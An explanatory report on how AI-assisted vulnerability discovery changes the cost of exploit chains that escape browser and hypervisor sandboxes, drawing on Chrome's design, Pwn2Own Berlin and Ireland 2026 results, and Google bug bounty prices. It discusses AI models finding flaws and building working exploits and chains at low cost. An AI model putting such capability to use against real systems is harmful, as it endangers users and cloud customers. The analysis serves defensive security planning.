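# How AI-assisted vulnerability discovery changes the cost of multi-stage sandbox escapes

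## Why several layers are expected to cost an attacker more

A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to keep the code inside it from reaching the rest of the machine. Web browsers run every web page's code in one because the user doesn't know who wrote it. Cloud companies do something similar with virtual machines, which let strangers rent parts of the same physical computer. In both cases, engineers expect some barriers to fail eventually, so they place several one behind another. Each barrier that an attacker must defeat separately is a layer. An exploit is a working attack built on a flaw, and a sandbox escape is an exploit that gets code out of a sandbox. An attacker facing several layers needs an exploit chain, which is a sequence of exploits that each defeat one layer. A full chain defeats every layer between the attacker's starting point and control of the machine.

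Software makers have long relied on exploit chains being expensive. In 2026, AI systems began to find flaws and write working exploits for sums an individual could afford. Whether layered containment remains useful now depends on how much each layer costs an attacker who has such a system, and on how those costs combine.

### How a browser and a virtual machine confine code

Google's Chrome is a convenient example because its engineers publish their designs. It is built on Chromium, an open-source project that splits the browser into processes, which are running programs that the operating system keeps separate. The browser process is a privileged controller, while a page's code runs in a renderer process that has almost no rights of its own. When a renderer needs something from the machine, it must send a request to the controller, which checks the request against a policy before acting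 on it. One design principle in Chromium's *Sandbox* is to assume that sandboxed code is malicious from almost the first moment it runs. Renderers handle content from any website, and Chromium's engineers expect attackers to take over some of them.

The first exploit against Chrome gives an attacker only limited access. Under Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers*, an attacker who runs arbitrary code inside a renderer should still be unable to read another site's cookies or passwords. Chrome runs different sites in different renderers, and the browser process checks which site each renderer may act for. On Android, where resources are tighter, only some sites get their own renderer, and the protection is weaker.

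Chrome's engineers have also kept adding layers. JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, runs in an engine called V8. The V8 team reported in April 2024 that every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks between 2021 and 2023 had begun with memory corruption in a renderer, and that 60% of those flaws lay in V8. The team built a smaller sandbox inside the renderer, which is meant to confine the damage to the engine's own memory and slows typical workloads by about 1% or less. In *Sandboxing V8*, Google's Samuel Groß wrote that an attacker would now need a V8 flaw, an escape from the V8 sandbox, and an escape from Chrome's sandbox. Nobody knew how much harder the second requirement would make an attack. The slides for the 2024 OffensiveCon talk *The V8 Heap Sandbox* end with that question and suggest that the only way to answer it was to build the sandbox and see what happened.

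A virtual machine puts the boundary lower, beneath an entire operating system. Code inside it runs on what looks like a complete computer. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, supplies the simulated hardware, controls what reaches the real machine, and separates virtual machines from the host and from each other. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2026) states that nearly everything in the public cloud runs this way and that cloud providers depend on it to separate customers who don't trust each other. The number of layers an attacker faces depends on where the attacker starts. A malicious program in someone else's virtual machine may first have to take over the operating system there, while a customer who rents the machine already controls that system and has one fewer layer to get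 through.

One flaw is rarely enough for an attacker, partly because there are several layers to get through and partly because a single flaw often permits only one forbidden action. Carlini and colleagues describe such an action as of little use on its own when all defences are on. A flaw must also be turned into an exploit. Chromium's *Security for Agents*, a guide for AI systems that audit the browser's code, distinguishes a proof of concept, which shows harmlessly that a bug exists, from an exploit, which uses the bug to do damage. The number of bugs is therefore a poor guide to the number of working attacks.

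Real attacks fit this expectation, but layers raise the cost only for attackers who need to cross them. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a yearly review for Google, describes several chains from 2025 that needed three or more flaws, most visibly on phones. It also describes attackers who needed only one flaw because they settled for less access, inside a single application or service.

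### Zero-days and N-days

The cost of exploiting a flaw depends mainly on who knows about it. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has not fixed yet, usually because the maker does not know about it. An N-day is publicly known and fixed, but still exploitable on machines without the update. To use a zero-day, an attacker has to find it or pay somebody who has. An attacker can locate an N-day by studying the published fix, but then has to turn it into an exploit during the patch gap, the time between the publication of a fix and its installation on users' machines.

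Charrier and colleagues found that the time between the disclosure of N-days and their widespread use by several groups was shrinking. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) says that AI models, which are good at working backwards from a fix, shorten it further, and recommends updating internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available.

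Published counts of zero-days use a narrower meaning of the word. The Google review lists 90 for 2025, counting only flaws that attackers used before a fix was public and that somebody later detected. A flaw that an AI system finds and its operator reports privately to the software's maker is not counted. Browser flaws made up less than a tenth of the 90, a historical low. The reviewers take this as a sign that hardening works, though they acknowledge that attackers have also become better at hiding.

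### Costs that add and chances that multiply

Take an attacker with money, no deadline and a private copy of the software. Let the layer cost be the money, labour and time needed to obtain a working exploit for one layer. The chain then costs the sum of its layer costs plus the work of joining them:

*total cost = c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + joining*

As an example with invented numbers, if a sandbox has three layers that each cost $100,000 to break, and combining the exploits costs nothing, the full chain costs $300,000. If AI makes two of the layers ten times cheaper to break, those two cost $10,000 each and the chain costs $120,000. The total has fallen by 60%, but further progress on those two layers can't bring it below $100,000, because the third layer still costs that much. A large saving on one layer is therefore weak evidence about the cost of a whole chain, and a defender with one layer that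 remains expensive to break may be safer than headlines suggest.

Joining the exploits can also add to the cost. Each later exploit has to start from the position the previous one leaves behind, and two exploits that work separately may not work together. If joining costs $50,000 in the example, the total falls from $350,000 to $170,000, and joining becomes the second largest cost.

Now take an attacker who gets one try. What matters here is the chance of getting through every layer in that try. If the layers fail independently of each other, it is the product of the separate chances:

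*chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃*

If an attacker has a 0.1 chance of getting through each of three layers, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.001, or one in a thousand. If the chance at each layer rises to 0.5, the overall chance rises to 0.125, or one in eight. A fivefold improvement at each layer therefore makes the attacker 125 times as likely to succeed. Every layer matters equally in this model, since a fivefold improvement at any one of them multiplies the overall chance by five. Layering looks most effective here against weak attackers, but it also loses value fastest as they improve.

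The two models are more similar than they look. If an attacker has unlimited tries but must begin each one at the outermost layer, a 0.1 chance of breaking each of three layers means 1,000 tries on average. If the attacker can instead finish one layer, keep the exploit and go on to the next, each layer takes ten tries on average and the whole chain takes thirty.

| Chance per layer (invented) | Chance of passing all three in one try | Average tries if each starts from the beginning | Average tries if the attacker keeps finished layers |
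|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 8 | 6 |

Each attempt costs money, so the last column is the additive model again. Layers multiply an attacker's cost only while the attacker cannot practise on one layer at a time.

Attackers can usually work on each stage of a browser exploit chain separately. Anyone can download Chrome and work on it in private, and Chromium's reporting rules accept evidence of a sandbox escape that starts from a simulated takeover of the renderer. The cost of developing a browser chain is therefore mostly the sum of the costs of its stages. The same applies to the spyware trade. *Buying Spying* (2024), from Google's Threat Analysis Group, describes companies that sell governments a finished exploit chain bundled with the spyware and the infrastructure to run it. The multiplicative model fits an attack on a live, monitored system that the attacker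 cannot copy, where the first failure raises an alarm. It also fits a pass-or-fail test in which an AI system has a fixed budget. Many attacks include a stage of each kind, because the attacker can take time to build the chain, but every exploit in it must then work on the victim's machine during the attack.

### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the chances of getting past each layer is correct only if getting past one layer doesn't change the chance of getting past the next. A flaw that affects several layers violates that condition. Chrome's sandbox on Windows relies on the operating system's own protections, and Chromium's engineers concede that a Windows bug could let malicious code bypass both the sandbox and the browser's policy. Charrier and colleagues found that all the browser sandbox escapes that came to light in 2025 went through components of the operating system or the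 device's hardware, and that none was generic to the browser's sandbox. The sample is small, but it points to the operating system and hardware that several layers depend on.

In another invented example, an attacker still has a 0.1 chance of getting through each of three layers, but two of the layers fail together one time in twenty because they depend on the same operating-system code. The chance of getting through all three is then 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. This is five times the chance for independent layers, although each layer alone is as strong as before.

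Shared skill has a larger effect. If nine attackers in ten are unskilled and have a 0.011 chance of breaking any given layer, while the tenth is an expert with a 0.9 chance, the average chance per layer is still 0.1. But an attacker picked at random now has a chance of about 0.073 of getting through all three layers, some 73 times the figure for independent layers, because the expert accounts for nearly all of the successes.

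Human experts of that kind are scarce, but a capable AI system can run in as many copies as its operator can pay for. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not train its model Claude Mythos Preview specifically for exploit work; the ability came with general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, progress should tend to raise an attacker's chances at every layer at once. This is closer to the case where the chances rise from 0.1 to 0.5 than to the case where two layers are easy to break and one is hard.

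Engineers can make escapes harder by choosing layers that fail for different reasons. The V8 sandbox attempts this. The V8 team found that flaws in the engine tend to be subtle logic errors that the usual memory protections do little to stop, whereas nearly all the flaws found in the new sandbox by April 2024 were simpler ones that those protections can prevent.

### One fix breaks the chain

A chain works only while all of its flaws remain open. In March 2025 the security company Kaspersky detected an espionage campaign against Russian media outlets, universities and government bodies that used a zero-day escape from Chrome's sandbox. The attackers had designed the escape to run with another exploit, which Kaspersky was unable to obtain. Google fixed the flaw behind the escape on 25 March, which was enough to block the entire chain, according to Kaspersky's *Operation ForumTroll* (2025).

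The more flaws a chain needs, the more likely it is that a fix will break it. If each flaw has an 80% chance of staying unfixed for a year (again an invented figure), an attack that needs one flaw has an 80% chance of surviving the year, and an attack that needs three has a 51% chance. Google's Threat Analysis Group, quoted by the trade publication TechTarget, said that chains are expensive and that spyware vendors lose development time every time researchers disclose a flaw.

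After a fix, the attacker has to replace only the broken exploit, which costs $100,000 in the earlier example, or $10,000 if the fix hit one of the cheap layers. Cheap discovery thus helps defenders who find the flaws first, but it also helps attackers repair their chains. A fix also protects only the machines that receive it, and some never do. For equipment that nobody can update, Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) recommends wrapping it in more restrictive layers, such as a firewall that its owner keeps up to date.

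### Friction and hard barriers

In the technical report accompanying Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, Carlini and colleagues distinguished friction, which makes an attack tedious or slow but still possible, from hard barriers, which block a kind of attack unless the attacker finds another flaw. Language models run at large scale get through tedious steps quickly, so defences that rely mainly on friction "may become considerably weaker against model-assisted adversaries".

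Three days later, Anthropic added everyday examples, sorted by whether the control would hold against somebody with unlimited patience. Extra hops between machines, rate limits, unusual port numbers and login codes sent by text message are friction. Hardware-bound credentials, expiring access tokens and network paths that do not exist are closer to hard barriers.

The term "hard barrier" slightly overstates the protection. Carlini and colleagues count randomizing the memory location of the kernel, the core of an operating system, as a hard barrier, but their own report includes cases in which the model got past it by finding one more flaw. In the additive model, friction adds hours to the cost of a layer, while a hard barrier adds another flaw that the attacker must find. Cheap machine labour removes the hours first. But finding flaws also takes labour, so if further flaws become cheap to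 find, hard barriers will lose value later too, unless no usable flaw remains behind them.

Some evidence suggests that barriers hold for now. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model had failed to exploit any of the remotely reachable flaws it had found. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also reports that a design change in Firefox defeated repeated attack attempts. The warning about friction was a forecast by the model's developer, and outsiders could inspect little of the material behind it because software makers had by then fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws concerned.

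### Price, labour, computing and time

Evidence about the resources an attacker needs to get through each layer comes in four measures, and there is no fixed rate for converting one into another. Price is what a buyer pays for an exploit, or what a software maker pays as a bug bounty to an outsider who reports a flaw. Labour is the working time of skilled people. Computing cost is the money spent running the AI system. Elapsed time is the calendar time from the start of the work to a working exploit.

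*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), found that developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days once somebody had a usable flaw. Well before AI entered the field, however, labour explained little of what buyers paid. Prices followed the exploit's value and the shortage of supply, so they can stay high for some time after the labour required has fallen sharply.

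The computing costs that Carlini and colleagues give for two of their exploits cover only the model's work from a known flaw onwards. One exploit, built from an N-day in the Linux kernel, cost under $1,000 and took half a day. The other, which needed two flaws, cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. These figures leave out the original search for the flaws, the salaries of the people who set up the experiment, and the several days the team spent checking and writing up the results.

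Searching for flaws also costs money. A thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but the total is the right measure of what it cost to find, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Doing the thousand runs in parallel takes far less time than doing them one after another, but costs the same.

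## Pwn2Own and the price of escaping a browser or hypervisor on stage

Buyers and sellers of exploits rarely disclose their terms, so hacking contests are among the few places where outsiders can see both a price and a result. The security company Trend Micro runs the best-known contest, Pwn2Own, through its bug bounty programme, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI). At the Berlin contest in May 2026, ZDI paid $175,000 for a browser sandbox escape and $200,000 for a virtual machine escape. Nobody competed for the largest prize, $250,000 for escaping Microsoft's hypervisor.

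### From announcement to disclosure

Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) published the Berlin targets and prizes on 12 March, two months before the contest, in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (2026). Contestants look for flaws and build their exploits in private, then use the contest only to demonstrate them. ZDI's rules require the products to run on fully patched systems in their default configuration. An entry wins the full prize only if neither the product's maker nor ZDI already knows of the flaws it uses. Each contestant gets three tries of up to ten minutes each, all within half an hour.

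If several contestants choose the same target, a random draw decides who goes first. The first to succeed wins the full prize, and later winners get less. In Berlin, the second winner usually gets half. ZDI also pays less for a "collision", an entry that relies on a flaw somebody has already reported. Winners hand over the exploit with a written explanation, and ZDI informs the product's makers. The makers then have 90 days to publish fixes before ZDI releases the technical details, according to Trend Micro.

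A contestant can therefore work on one layer at a time at home, and the total work is the sum of the work on each layer. On stage, every exploit has to succeed in the same attempt, so their success rates multiply. If a chain contains four exploits that each work 80% of the time (an invented figure), the whole chain works in 41% of tries, and at least one of three tries succeeds 79% of the time. A team with a real full chain would still fail all three tries about one time in five, so a failure on stage is weak evidence that the target is secure.

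### A separate price for each browser layer

ZDI sets a separate prize for each layer of a browser exploit. A contestant can stop after taking over the renderer or try for a larger prize by escaping, either through the browser's own sandbox or through the operating system's kernel.

| Browser | Renderer only | Renderer and sandbox escape | Renderer and kernel | Entries in Berlin, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
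| Google Chrome | $75,000 | $175,000 | $125,000 | None |
| Microsoft Edge | $75,000 | $175,000 | $125,000 | One sandbox escape, which succeeded with four flaws |
| Apple Safari | $75,000 | $125,000 | $175,000 | Two for the renderer: one failed, one withdrew |
| Mozilla Firefox | $50,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Three for the renderer: one failed, two withdrew |

On Chrome, the second layer adds $100,000 if the contestant goes through the sandbox, but only $50,000 through the Windows kernel. On Safari, the kernel route pays more. In a separate category, ZDI offered $30,000 for taking over Windows 11 from an ordinary user account. It makes sense that the same step pays more from inside a browser, because a renderer has far fewer rights than an ordinary user's programs. ZDI set these prices before anybody had entered, so they reflect what it thought an exploit was worth, or how badly it wanted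 to see one.

Only one of the six browser entries tried to get past the first layer. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) records that Orange Tsai of the DEVCORE Research Team combined four flaws to escape the sandbox of Edge, Microsoft's browser, and won the full $175,000. According to Trend Micro's report, none of the four was catastrophic on its own, which fits the expectation that a browser escape takes several flaws. The report also traces them to what Microsoft adds to Chromium, the code that Edge shares with Chrome, so the result is poor evidence about the cost of escaping Chrome.

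### Hypervisors and the unclaimed $250,000

In the hypervisor category, the attacker starts inside a virtual machine and has to run code on the host or in the hypervisor. The Zero Day Initiative kept its two largest hypervisor prizes the same from 2025 to 2026 but changed the rest of the list. The 2025 figures come from its *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin and Introducing an AI Category*.

| Hypervisor | Prize in 2025 | Prize in 2026 | Entries in Berlin, 2026 |
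|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Hyper-V Client | $250,000 | $250,000 | None |
| VMware ESX | $150,000 | $150,000, plus a $50,000 bonus | Two: one succeeded with one flaw, one failed |
| VMware Workstation | $80,000 | Not a target | |
| Oracle VirtualBox | $40,000 | Not a target | |
| KVM, part of Linux | Not a target | $50,000, plus a $50,000 bonus | None |

Companies use ESX, which runs directly on a server's hardware, to host many virtual machines on one computer. Contestants first broke out of it at Pwn2Own in 2025. In 2026 Nguyen Hoang Thach of STARLabs SG did so with a single flaw, according to Childs, and also earned the bonus for running code in a second virtual machine on the same host. The bonus covers what cloud customers fear most, an attack on their virtual machine from a stranger's. VMware (2026) released a fix on 29 July, 74 days after the demonstration.

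Several news reports described the $250,000 Hyper-V prize as unclaimed, and ZDI's records confirm this. None of the 49 entries in the full schedule in Childs is for Hyper-V, so no contestant tried to break it on stage. The schedule also has no entry for Firecracker, Amazon's software for small virtual machines, although Amazon's cloud division had co-sponsored the contest and helped raise the Firecracker prize to $100,000.

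Over the three days, ZDI paid $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days. Of the 49 scheduled entries, 36 worked (some using flaws that were already known), eight failed and contestants withdrew five. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) lists the failures: Safari, Firefox, ESX, Microsoft SharePoint, Red Hat's version of Linux, Oracle's AI database, OpenAI's Codex and an Nvidia tool for running containers. Only two of the eight browser and hypervisor entries worked, compared with 34 of the other 41.

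Layered targets being harder would explain that gap. But eight entries is a small sample, and at least some of the three browser withdrawals may have had nothing to do with how hard the browser was to break.

### Google's standing contest for KVM

KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, plausibly has an empty row in the table because Google pays more for the same kind of exploit. Google's contest, kvmCTF, is open all the time instead of for three days a year. Participants log in to a test system and try to attack the host from a virtual machine. If they succeed, they get a "flag", a piece of data that proves it. Only zero-days in KVM itself count.

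Google (2024) set the reward for a full escape at $250,000, five times the basic Pwn2Own prize for KVM. Partial results earn less: $100,000 for writing anywhere in the host's memory, $50,000 for reading anywhere in it or for a more limited kind of writing, $20,000 for crashing the host, and $10,000 for the most limited kind of reading. The step from $100,000 to $250,000 suggests that Google places a high value on a finished exploit, even when the attacker already has a powerful flaw.

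Google has paid the top reward at least once. *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* reports a 2026 award for a flaw that had gone unnoticed in Linux for 16 years. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs*, the researcher who found the flaw said it was the basis of a kvmCTF entry.

Somebody therefore had a working KVM escape that year, but nobody entered one in Berlin. Google was offering $250,000, so there was little reason to compete for $50,000, or $100,000 with the bonus, and risk failing within half an hour. The lack of Hyper-V entries likewise doesn't prove that Hyper-V is hard to escape.

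### More entries than the stage could hold

AI clearly increased the number of people who wanted to compete. In an interview for Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026), Childs confirmed that submissions to ZDI had risen 450% in a year. Close to 100 contest entries arrived in the last 72 hours before registration closed. Childs called the increase "the direct result of researchers using AI tools", both to find flaws and to write the documents that registration requires. Some of the increase may therefore come from the paperwork taking less effort.

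The first day of the contest had 22 entries, compared with 11 attempts in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025). Even so, for the first time, ZDI had to turn away researchers with working exploits. It rejected more than 150 researchers, according to an outside tally that Security Point Break had not verified.

One of them, who goes by ggwhyp, had a full chain for Firefox on Windows. After the rejection, ggwhyp reported the flaws to Mozilla, which released a fix in the week of the contest. Childs confirmed that this fix eliminated other Firefox entries. It also left the public record misleading, because Firefox finished the contest without a successful attack even though a full chain against it had existed a few days earlier.

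Most contestants also told Trend Micro's staff that they had used AI agents to survey targets, find flaws or develop exploits, and only a few teams had used none. A company researcher gives more detail in Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), based on conversations with contestants who had attacked AI products. All of them had used a language model, nearly all for the written explanation that winners must provide. Many had used a coding agent to look for flaws, and everyone reported a high rate of false alarms at that stage. The researcher concluded that the advantage was speed, not accuracy.

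None of these contestants reported using Claude Mythos Preview. The Pwn2Own Berlin results are therefore evidence of what skilled people could do with more widely available tools. They are weak evidence about sandbox escapes, because the interviews did not include the Edge and ESX winners.

ZDI tightened its entry rules for the next contest, held in Ireland in October. *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Childs, 2026) limited entries to 80 and required contestants to have earned a total of at least $15,000 from ZDI, with up to ten places for newcomers. The number of entries before and after this change doesn't measure how many people can write exploits.

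### Three successful attacks on one phone

The October contest had more than 60 entries, including a record number for phones (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, 2026). It offered $300,000 for a remote attack on Google's Pixel 10, more than any browser or hypervisor prize in Berlin. Three teams succeeded against a fully patched phone (Jungco, *Pixel 10 Hacked 3 Times at Pwn2Own Ireland Despite Patches*, 2026). Ikotas Labs won the full $300,000 at the end of the competition with a chain of several flaws. Another team, Xint, received $150,000 because its entry involved a collision (Gibson, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*, 2026).

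These attacks are not directly comparable with the browser escapes in Berlin, because the rules allowed contestants to reach the phone over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or the short-range radio used for contactless payments, as well as through its default browser. The attacks do show that a very large prize doesn't mean a target can't be compromised.

Prize money alone did not determine which targets contestants chose, either. On the first day, three teams tried a remote attack on Samsung's Galaxy S26 for $50,000 each, while only one tried the Pixel for six times as much. Contestants also consider how likely they are to succeed, which targets they already know, and how many rivals they expect.

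### What a prize can show about cost

A prize can be far higher than the winner's costs. Prizes also depend at least as much on the importance of the product as on the number of barriers the attacker must get past. ZDI paid $200,000 for a single flaw in ESX and $175,000 for four in Edge. It also paid $200,000 for an attack on Microsoft's Exchange mail server that needed three flaws and involved no escape from a browser or virtual machine.

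A claimed prize puts a rough ceiling on cost, because a team presumably enters only if it expects the reward to be worth the work. That expected reward is less than the headline figure. If both ESX teams had brought working exploits, and the second winner had received the usual half, each could have expected $150,000 on average before the draw. Contestants also have to allow for collisions, last-minute fixes and failure on stage. But a winner's reputation brings in clients and jobs, so some would compete even at a loss. The ceiling applies only to experts as skilled as these contestants, and the true cost could be a small fraction of it.

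An unclaimed prize doesn't set a floor in the same way. Hyper-V may simply be very hard to escape, or few researchers may know it well enough to try. Somebody with a working exploit may also have preferred to sell it to another buyer, keep it for later use or avoid publishing the method. Places were limited, so contestants who planned to attack Hyper-V may have been rejected, and the schedule doesn't show what rejected contestants had planned to attack. The same explanations could apply to Chrome's empty row, especially as Google runs its own reward programme for Chrome exploits.

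The number of teams that bring different exploits for the same layer may be a better guide to the cost of breaking it than the prize is. In Berlin, five teams tried to take over Windows 11 from an ordinary user account, and all five succeeded without a collision. This suggests that the layer is probably not expensive to break for people with their skills. ZDI paid them $75,000 in total, half of what five full prizes would have been, because every winner after the first received a reduced reward. Only three entries in the contest attempted to escape a browser's sandbox or a hypervisor. The operating system's kernel therefore looks cheaper to break than the other layers, although an exploit that works from a user account may not work from inside a browser.

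Comparing totals across years is less helpful, because ZDI had added more AI products with modest prizes by 2026, and repeat winners on the same target received less. The Berlin contest yielded 28 zero-days for $1,078,750 in 2025 and 47 for $1,298,250 in 2026, so the average payment per flaw fell 28%, from about $38,500 to $27,600. But the prizes for escaping ESX and Hyper-V did not fall, and Childs announced increases for browsers.

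Most contestants chose AI products and operating systems over the targets with the largest prizes. If widely available AI tools had already made escapes easy by May 2026, more of them should have gone after those prizes. This is modest evidence that the best-defended layers still took experts a lot of work to break with ordinary AI help. The evidence would be stronger if ZDI had been able to admit everyone who applied, and if the contestants had been using the most capable models.

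## What software makers and brokers pay for escapes

Software makers buy exploits all year, while Pwn2Own buys them for only a few days at a time. Google's reward programme for Chrome is especially informative because Google sets different prices for a single flaw, a sandbox escape and a full chain, and has changed them often since 2012. In late April 2026 it cut the base reward for a common type of flaw to $500 but kept the reward for a full chain at up to $250,000. In October it raised the base reward to $2,000. Finding flaws had surely not become four times harder since April, so the rewards don't simply follow costs, and the April cut doesn't by itself show that AI had made single flaws cheap to find and left full chains as expensive as ever.

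### Google's prices up to 2024

By Google's own account, its early prices rose with difficulty. In 2012 outsiders were reporting far fewer flaws in Chromium than before, which Google took as a sign that flaws had become harder to find. It added bonuses of $1,000 or more for flaws that were especially easy to exploit or that turned up in well-tested code. *Chromium Vulnerability Rewards Program* (2012) gives two examples of rewards, which came to $2,000 and $4,000 with the bonuses. Google had occasionally paid $10,000 for exceptional contributions, and it listed an escape from the renderer among the things that might impress its panel.

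In 2019 Google tripled its maximum baseline reward, and ITPro's *Google triples rewards for Chromium bug hunters* also reports a rise to $150,000 for chains that keep control of a Chromebook. For six months from June 2023, Google offered up to $180,000 for the first full Chrome chain and up to $120,000 for later ones. These were triple and double the usual rewards, so the normal maximum was $60,000. Google (2023) wanted working exploits because they show its engineers how attackers might get through Chrome and what to harden. That information is worth the same to a software maker however little the chain cost to build.

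The bonus had expired by April 2024. That month's version of Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offered $15,000 for taking over the renderer and $40,000 for escaping from it. In August Google raised these rewards to $55,000 and $250,000. The new rules let a researcher who did both claim both rewards, for a total of $305,000. The reward for a basic report of a renderer flaw, with no working exploit, stayed at $7,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Now Offering Up to $250,000 for Chrome Vulnerabilities* reports that Google raised the rewards because it wanted researchers to investigate the full consequences of a flaw.

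| Revision | Single flaw | Sandbox escape | Full chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | $2,000 and $4,000 in Google's examples | No fixed price; up to about $10,000 for exceptional work | No fixed price |
| June 2023 (temporary) | No change | No change | $180,000 for the first, $120,000 for later ones |
| April 2024 | $7,000, or $15,000 with an exploit | $20,000, or $40,000 with an exploit | $55,000 |
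| August 2024 | $7,000, or $55,000 with an exploit | $25,000, or $250,000 with an exploit | $305,000 |
| April 2026 | $500 base, more if easier to reach or exploit | Same base for a memory-safety flaw | $250,000 |
| October 2026 | $2,000 base, up to $8,000 in the renderer | Up to $20,000 without a full chain | No change announced |

These figures are maximums, except for the 2012 examples and the base rewards. The 2024 figure for a single flaw is for one in the renderer. Google's actual payments vary widely. Its *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2024), published with a Chrome release that August, lists $36,000 for one flaw and $11,000 for another.

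The August 2024 prices also provide real figures for the additive model. The renderer reward was 18% of the maximum for a chain. If the rewards had equalled the cost of breaking each layer, the chain would still have cost $250,000 even if AI had made the renderer free to break.

### April 2026: $500 for a flaw, $250,000 for a chain

The new $500 base applied to memory-safety flaws, errors that let a program read or change memory it should not touch. Google multiplied the base depending on how easily an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw. Researchers complained that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their previous size, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. Google also ended the bonuses it had introduced in 2025 for taking over the renderer or gaining unrestricted access to its memory.

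*Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Google's reasons. AI had made it much easier to explain the cause of a flaw, propose a fix and find similar flaws. Google's own tools could now do much of this too, so it preferred a short proof that a flaw existed to a long description. Google also said that structural changes to its products were making full exploit chains increasingly difficult. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* reports that Google would also favour the kinds of flaw that AI tools still found harder to detect.

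Google's explanation for ending the renderer bonuses is the most direct evidence about the cost of a single layer. Android Authority's *Google will pay you $1.5M if you can hack Pixel's Titan M2* (2026) quotes Google as saying that AI had made such finds "almost routine". Twenty months earlier, Google offered up to $55,000 for one. Google has an interest in describing what it buys as common, but it also sees every report it receives, and few outsiders are in a better position to know.

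Google's cuts left in place a $250,128 bonus for defeating MiraclePtr, a Chrome defence that makes one common kind of memory flaw much harder to exploit. Since August 2024 Google has not counted flaws protected by MiraclePtr as security issues, so it pays nothing for finding one and pays the bonus only for exploiting one despite the defence. This is a sensible way to set rewards when flaws are plentiful and the defence is hard to defeat.

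Under the 2024 rules, $250,000 was the reward for the escape alone, and the renderer reward was added to it. News reports later described the full-chain reward as unchanged at $250,000. If that sum now covers the whole chain, the maximum has fallen by 18%, which would be a small cut compared with those for single flaws.

Google raised three of its Android rewards by exactly 50%. The top reward, for taking over a Pixel phone and its security chip without any action by the user, rose from $1 million to $1.5 million if the attacker's control survives a restart, and from $500,000 to $750,000 if it doesn't. The reward for extracting data from the phone's secure hardware rose from $250,000 to $375,000. It would be odd if three different attacks had become harder by the same proportion, so Google was probably setting a priority rather than estimating costs.

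Google said the changes were not meant to save money and that it expected to pay out more in total than in 2025. That year it paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers. This was over 40% more than the year before, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The average was about $22,900 per researcher, but it covers all of Google's programmes, from Android to AI products, so it is weak evidence of what Google pays for Chrome bugs. TechRadar puts Google's total payouts since 2010 at more than $81 million.

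### Programmes that stopped taking reports

Some programmes could not handle the number of reports, whatever they paid. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people who find flaws in widely used open-source software, had paused new submissions by the time of Google's April changes. SecurityWeek attributed the pause to a surge in AI-assisted research and said that reports were increasingly outpacing the capacity to fix the flaws. In July, Hale (2026) reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub, the code-hosting company, had kept its programme open but split it into public and private schemes.

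Google also closed part of its open-source reward programme in early October, when it stopped accepting reports of flaws in its own products. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, blames invalid AI-generated reports that overwhelmed the reviewers. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*, says Google had already warned in March about reports of trivial or imaginary flaws.

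A false report takes time to reject even though it describes nothing an attacker could use. As with the Pwn2Own entries, a rise in submissions is therefore poor evidence that exploits have become cheaper.

### October 2026: a partial reversal

On 13 October, about a week after news of that pause, Google quadrupled Chrome's base reward to $2,000. Antipov (2026) lists the new prices in a Russian report, *Google передумала экономить на хакерах. Награды за дыры Chrome выросли вчетверо* ("Google changed its mind about economising on hackers. Rewards for Chrome holes quadrupled"). A flaw in the renderer could now earn up to $8,000. The maximum for a flaw in Chrome's more privileged processes was $20,000, which required showing that a web page could control what the flaw wrote to memory. Google also offered up to $20,000 for escapes from the browser's sandbox that don't rely on memory flaws. Getting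 past the smaller V8 sandbox earned a flat $5,000.

These prices were still lower than before the April cut. In August 2024, a roughly comparable demonstration in a process outside the sandbox could earn up to $90,000, over four times the new maximum. Google had therefore cut its rewards for partial progress on the escape as well as for the renderer. In 2024 a finished escape paid less than three times as much as this kind of partial result, but by October 2026 a full chain paid more than twelve times as much.

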